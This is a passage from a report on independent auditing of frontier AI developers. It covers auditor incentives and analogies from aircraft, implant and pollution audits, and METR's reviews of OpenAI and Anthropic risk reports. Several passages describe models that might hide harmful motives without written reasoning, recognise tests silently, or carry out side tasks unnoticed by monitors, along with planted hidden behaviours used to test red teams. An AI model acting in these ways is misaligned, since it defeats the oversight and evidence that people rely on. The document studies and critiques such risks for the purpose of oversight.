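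The answers to three of the four questions would have supported testing the implants. A dangerous implant could injure many people, PIP saved money by cheating, and a laboratory could have analysed the gel. The fourth question, how close the product was to the limit, had no reliable answer because PIP had supplied the documents. An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor by showing it one version of a safeguard and releasing another. Reviewing the developer's test plans would not reveal this, but trying a few known attacks through an ordinary customer account might.

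### The Boeing 737 MAX

PIP deceived an outside certifier, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handed much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf because it has too few engineers to check everything. For the 737 MAX, the delegated work came to include the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically.

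Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. Key FAA certification engineers later told government investigators they had not known about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

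Delegation makes sense for routine parts that engineers understand well. MCAS was a poor candidate because a failure could be catastrophic and because Boeing had a commercial reason to present it as a minor change. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive new pilot training. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has itself reviewed the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

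## Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor may go easy on a developer that chose it, pays it and can replace it next year, even if the auditor knows which claims to retest and runs its own tests. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors measured factories' pollution themselves and often reported false results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. If the report shows a violation, the regulator can fine the plant or close it.

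Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the state's two largest industrial regions. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
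- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

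Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that the plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new system. Around three in ten plants filed no audit report, and correcting for this reduces the estimated fall from 23 percentage points to 19. Pollution from plants in the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

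Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen it as their auditor, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Low prices were also part of the problem. An audit usually sold for less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors had probably made up their readings.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. An auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. The repeat visits were a serious threat to auditors who faked reports. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of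 a repeat visit, an auditor that faked reports for ten plants had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one check.

A pollution reading is much easier to check than a claim about a language model, because a second team can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later. The size of the effect may therefore differ for AI, but an AI auditor that wants to be hired again has the same motive to please its client.

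### A high score before a food-poisoning outbreak

Process audits can fail in a similar way. In July 2011 an auditor inspected Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower that was paying for the audit. The auditor looked over the packing house and its procedures and noted that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant, but tested nothing for bacteria. The farm scored 96 out of 100, a "superior" rating. About a week later people began to fall ill with *Listeria* from the farm's melons, and 33 of them died. Government inspectors later found the bacteria on the packing equipment.

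The payment may not have caused the high score, since the farm would probably have scored 96 on that checklist whoever paid. But an auditor that competes for growers' business has little reason to adopt a stricter checklist. Critics of Common Criteria made a similar complaint about laboratories that sellers pay.

### What AI auditors sign

Developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each outside evaluator. Brundage and colleagues say that this gives developers substantial influence over the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Some developers don't disclose who their evaluators are. Even an honest audit can be ineffective if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems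 to have covered too little to change employers' behavior.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements and must submit research to the company for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Under the contracts, the evaluator's findings, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are all OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator that discovered a danger before a model's release could not warn the public without the company's consent.

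OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause it published does not limit its review to those grounds. It has approved several reports, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it has refused or how much evaluators changed their reports to get approval.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues agree that it should not, but they consider that rule insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on the results. Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

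Anthropic has proposed somewhat better terms. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered embedded evaluators the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She has a point, since a finding that a safeguard doesn't work is nearly always sensitive for security. The promise would not mean much unless Anthropic let somebody else settle disputes about redactions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports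 that METR received its access in October.

### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit" of what happened. Around the end of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

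OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what each person had done. Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of violations and did not link the dismissals to METR.

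Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say they followed the norms of the time and OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

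The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing his job. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably tell it less. The three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI kept working with METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The protocols for these pilots cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found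 that the pilots appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Apollo Research won one valuable concession, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers of Apollo's report should at least be able to learn that its access was incomplete.

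### Remedies and what they cost

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and one that is good at biology may be poor at detecting deception. A developer would also have to show its secrets to an auditor it had not chosen, and that auditor might have worked for a competitor the month before. For now, having a regulator pick a suitable auditor for each job would be more practical. This would also prevent shopping, provided the regulator resisted lobbying.

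Fees could come from a shared pool even if developers kept some say over who audits them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing all six companies in the White House accord would cost at least about $6 million, a modest amount for these companies. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the first contributors. If the Forum also decided who received the money, auditors would depend on the whole industry instead of on one client, so an independent board should make that decision.

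Another option is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15% and ten to meet the 10% limit. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord would exceed both limits. It could take on smaller AI companies, but selling consulting to the developers it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

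Cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving straight between a developer and its auditor, are also hard to apply in such a small field. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing. Nothing suggests that this has affected Apollo's work, but a strict rule could exclude many of the people who understand the subject best. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit.

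Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties such as biology, which would go further than California's planned public register. But Gujarat shows that credentials alone can achieve little. Auditors there needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They still filed false reports because the regulator barely reviewed them.

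Someone therefore has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. To be effective, it would have to repeat some tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. If each repeat cost as much as the original, repeating a fifth of the tests would add about 20% to the cost of testing. It would also take up scarce experts' time.

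The easiest remedy is for evaluators to agree on minimum conditions and refuse to work without them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says that their pay should not depend on results. The speakers listed for the group's launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, came from organisations such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would have to work under these terms. Shared terms make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator that will accept worse ones. But developers must agree to the terms in their contracts, and they can still choose whom to hire.

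In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on their clients. Under the White House accord, each company will instead hire its own auditor.

### When the company also supplies the evidence

A process auditor at an AI company has to rely on records and staff that the company controls, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could take its own sample from a chimney. Even a process auditor with no reason to be lenient can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the invented developer had left a forty-first flaw off its list and deleted the log. An auditor chosen at random and paid from a pool would still count 40 flaws, and so would a second auditor checking the first. A second red team might find the missing flaw by attacking the model.

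| Remedy | In a process audit | In independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses and pays the auditor | Essential, since conclusions rest on judgement and are hard to prove wrong | Important, though a second team can expose a false result |
| Repeating part of the work | Catches careless or dishonest reviews, but not missing records | Very useful |
| Cooling-off periods | More important, since auditors judge the work of staff they may know | Less important |
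| Accreditation | Must cover auditing skills as well as AI | Must cover skill at testing |
| Protected, private interviews with staff | Essential | Useful for learning where to test |
| The right to publish gaps in access | Essential, since readers cannot see what the company withheld | Important, especially when the developer limits time or access to the model |

Interviews matter because documents alone can mislead or overwhelm an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also warned that embedded auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the individual auditors would reduce this risk, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

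A process auditor also needs a way to respond when a developer withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. If the invented developer would not show its red team's logs, the auditor would treat the claimed success rate as unsupported, so the developer would gain nothing by hiding them.

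## Reviewing the developer's methods, records and reasoning

Suppose the invented developer hands over the logs of its red team's 2,000 attempts, 15 of which succeeded. An auditor can take six steps to review the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed:

1. Fix the claim and the threshold before seeing the results. A developer that decides afterwards what counts as an "attempt" or as "prohibited help" can pick the definition that suits it. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score the attempts, and the model has an even chance of meeting the limit under each. If the five results were independent, the model would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of meeting the limit under at least one. Real scoring methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer would still gain by choosing late. An auditor who arrives after the tests can ask for a dated record of the original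 definitions.
2. Check that the test measures what the claim is about. If the red team typed every attempt in English and in a single conversation, the auditor can't extend the result to other languages or to requests split across conversations.
3. Check the elicitation. In a test of a dangerous capability, the auditor asks which prompts, tools and extra training the testers used, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If they were, the model can probably do better than its best score. In a test of safeguards, the auditor asks how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.
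4. Read raw transcripts, the full records of what the testers entered and what the model did. The auditor should choose them, at least partly at random. A summary may count an attempt as a failure because the model refused, because it tried and lacked the ability, or because the software crashed. These mean very different things for safety.
5. Recompute the scores. If 500 of the 2,000 attempts ended in a software crash, only 1,500 should count, and 15 successes would make a rate of exactly 1%. The developer's own data would then no longer support its claim.
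6. Follow the argument from the results to the decision to release the model. The auditor lists the claims behind the decision and asks which of them would change it if they were wrong.

The auditor can do all of this without running the model. Rerunning a sample of the tests, or planting flaws for the red team to find, would give firmer evidence, but reading alone can reveal a lot. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has published such reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic.

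### OpenAI's worst-case experiments on gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or watch how people use it, so before the release it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Then they checked whether it reached "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in OpenAI's safety framework.

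OpenAI asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. It thought independent tests would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a good reason, since an outside team with less computing power might have produced a weaker model and a falsely reassuring score. But OpenAI hopes to use the same approach wherever outsiders lack the access to run tests themselves, and it decides how much access they get. It could instead lend them computing power and staff.

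METR and the other reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. They also met the researchers to ask questions. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, another model, on which OpenAI had tried malicious fine-tuning first. The reviewers could therefore suggest improvements before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, when changes were easier to make. METR relied on OpenAI's explanations and the published paper to learn what the company had done with the suggestions.

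OpenAI kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the elicitation or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. That is hardly enough time for a laboratory trial with volunteers, for example. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether it should release the model. OpenAI's threat model covered only attackers with few resources, so it excluded cases such as a biology start-up heavily retraining the model and publishing the result for others to build on.

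Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's classification might depend on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI acted on much of this advice. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on the new version. It added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, so that the model could practise a task close to the test. It also described the attacker it had assumed and published results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, which helps to show whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. METR had asked for graphs showing how scores in biology and cybersecurity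 rise as the model uses more computing power per question, and OpenAI provided them for one test.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR does not explain the difference, but OpenAI may have included a high-urgency request that METR classed as only partially addressed. On either count, the review did more to strengthen the tests OpenAI had already planned than to add new ones.

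OpenAI partially addressed METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". It first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had trained the model hard enough, but not whether the resulting scores were low enough. OpenAI also used its right to approve the text to have METR remove a comparison between the draft and the final paper on this point, because it treats drafts as confidential.

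A company may have a reason to keep its thresholds from the public, for instance if they would show an attacker which skills matter most, but that reason doesn't apply to a reviewer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

### Questions that changed Anthropic's answers

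METR reviewed a set of experiments in the gpt-oss case, but for Anthropic it has reviewed whole arguments that a model is safe enough. Anthropic wrote the first as a pilot in the summer of 2025, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, a critique by the company's internal stress-testing team, samples of data from its behavioural tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody knew of anything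 that might make the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

A checklist like this helps guard against omissions. A developer that never mentions an awkward fact can later say that nobody asked, but if it has denied the fact in writing, employees can recognise the false statement and report it. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers.

The checklist also exposed an honest mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading that reasoning, and a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

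METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's inference that Opus 4 would have shown signs of any harmful motive, because it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be complex. Training could make it a habit that needs no written reasoning, and the model might learn to recognise a test without saying so. METR thought this unlikely for a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was low. A draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had dealt with many of them by then.

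METR had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust, including the estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the answers, but one interview is weak evidence about a large company.

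METR distinguished this work from building its own case about a model's risks. In the pilot, Anthropic chose the evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A few months later, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

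In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers revealed problems that the report had not mentioned. One was that Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of the unscanned tasks, which largely reassured METR.

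In another answer, Anthropic admitted that there were methodological problems in its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing, and that the model was probably less skilled at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. This is the right way to treat an error, even one that made the model look more dangerous, because a careless test can err in either direction.

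METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but raised two major objections. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios to look for misconduct, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Its main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a small survey of its own employees.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied even more on the same survey in its February 2026 risk report, in a section on the danger that a model could automate scientific research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer establish an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic therefore asked 16 staff members whether the model met the threshold, and reported that none believed it did.

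METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can learn from seeing a survey's questions. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it, as would someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

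The result was not unanimous at first, since five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, following up only the inconvenient answers can bias a survey. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question too. One of the five had never directly answered it, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no clear answer.

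METR also objected to the survey's wording. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had found in earlier research that software developers were poor judges of how much AI affected their work.

The argument had a gap that even a perfect survey would not have filled. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

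For each major claim, METR separately graded how adequately Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. The separation was important because METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field. A reviewer working before release would not have had evidence from public use.

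Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the expected changes. METR (2026) recommended the first review. Other auditors should copy this practice. If an auditor publishes a review of only the corrected report, readers never learn what was wrong with the original, which they need to know to judge how careful the developer is.

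### An estimate that readers could not check

By the autumn of 2026, METR's question about partial automation had become urgent. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR reviewed two parts of that report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research.

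According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that section than in the public one. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

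Brinsa reports that METR suggested Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the figure as roughly two rather than below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but misleading because the uncertainty was much larger than 0.03. Only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed the problem.

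On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR was now making its own case, but it was using Anthropic's records. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

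METR analysed Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An auditor who checked only Anthropic's arithmetic would have missed how much the estimate depended on these assumptions.

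From all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

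Readers can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

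Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a publication that helps every developer go faster could increase the risk. But the redacted evidence also helps show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, so the company had an interest in the outcome. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. It would be better if a regulator or a second auditor routinely read the unredacted report and stated publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

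The table compares the five reviews. METR saw the most in its November review, but it could share the smallest proportion of the important information with readers.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, a few conversations with staff | Small parts of the report; the checklist answers |
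| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of the report; much of the correspondence |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, an internal review, some monitoring results | The underlying survey and monitoring data |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Parts of that report; nothing from METR's review |
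| November 2026 | Automated research, August report, and the pace of progress | The private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Missing records and missing tests

METR found weak elicitation, unsupported inferences and vague thresholds because these problems left traces in the documents or in the answers to its questions. A record that the developer has removed may leave no trace. In the invented example, the auditor could look for gaps in the numbering of the test runs, or compare the red team's log with the bill for computing power. If the team paid for 10,000 attempts and logged 2,000, the company would have to explain the other 8,000. But the company also keeps the bills, and if it were careful, it would falsify those too.

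Developers can also narrow a review openly. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion on this. METR disclosed the gap, so readers at least know about it.

Missing tests are a problem even when the developer is honest. A good reviewer will suggest some, as METR did for gpt-oss, but people who only read about a system see it largely as its builders describe it. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the limits of Opus 4.6, together with the company's security and monitoring, made it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. Two weeks later, according to its *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of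 Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. It took this attack to find several new vulnerabilities, though they may not have been serious enough to change METR's earlier judgement.

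## Measuring how many flaws internal testing misses

METR's attack on Anthropic's systems revealed new vulnerabilities, but a list of missed flaws doesn't show what share of all flaws a company catches. To estimate how much internal testing misses, an auditor can plant flaws for the developer's red team to find, compare the red team's findings with another team's, or count the flaws outsiders discover after release. Rerunning some of the developer's tests only shows whether the recorded results are right.

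### Rerunning a sample

Suppose 5% of the hypothetical red team's 2,000 recorded results are wrong. If the auditor reruns 30 attempts chosen at random, it has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one error. With 59 reruns, the chance rises to 95%.

That is enough to expose a carelessly kept log, but not to confirm a claim close to its limit. The red team recorded 15 successes in 2,000 attempts, so five more successes wrongly logged as failures would disprove the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those five, the auditor would have to rerun about 900 attempts. This is practical if a computer can replay the prompts, but not if skilled people have to improvise each conversation again.

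These figures hold only for a random sample. An auditor that picks surprising or borderline results will probably find more errors per rerun, but can't use those reruns to estimate the error rate of the whole log. It can rerun both a random sample and a hand-picked one if it reports their results separately.

A model's answers vary, so a different result on the second run isn't always an error. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, can also change results, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The auditor should therefore run each sampled attempt several times. If an attack works one time in ten and the red team tried it once and correctly recorded a failure, ten reruns would still have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success.

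An auditor that reruns a badly designed test repeats the test's mistakes. For example, the developer's scoring program might count every answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when the model then gives the prohibited help. All 59 reruns would match the log, and the auditor could truthfully report no discrepancies. The auditor also needs to run its own tests, as in a Common Criteria evaluation.

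### Planting flaws

The auditor can measure what the red team misses by giving it a copy of the system with flaws added on purpose. For example, the auditor might have the misuse filter switched off for one type of uploaded file, or have the model retrained to answer one kind of prohibited question. A few engineers make the changes and keep them secret from the red team, which then tests the copy with its usual time and budget. The company must keep the copy away from customers.

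Suppose the red team finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70%. With so few planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the red team also finds 70% of real flaws, the 40 it found would be out of about 57 (40 ÷ 0.7), so it missed about 17. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 7 to 43. Planting 100 flaws would narrow the interval to about 60% to 78%, but inventing 100 realistic flaws would be a lot of work.

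The interval accounts only for chance. The larger worry is that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of each planted flaw and the red team may well think of it too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes experiments of this kind from July 2025, acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not represent how real models behave.

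A planted flaw can also be too weak to count. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models that others had trained to have hidden behaviours. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. If four of the auditor's 20 flaws had not worked, the red team would have found 14 of the 16 working flaws, or 88%. The auditor should therefore confirm that each flaw works before counting it as missed.

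It should also include some unaltered copies. A red team that called everything a flaw would find all 20, and only its false alarms on the unaltered copies would show that it was flagging indiscriminately.

### Comparing two teams

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and catching another batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the first batch must have included much of the population. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects two inspectors have missed.

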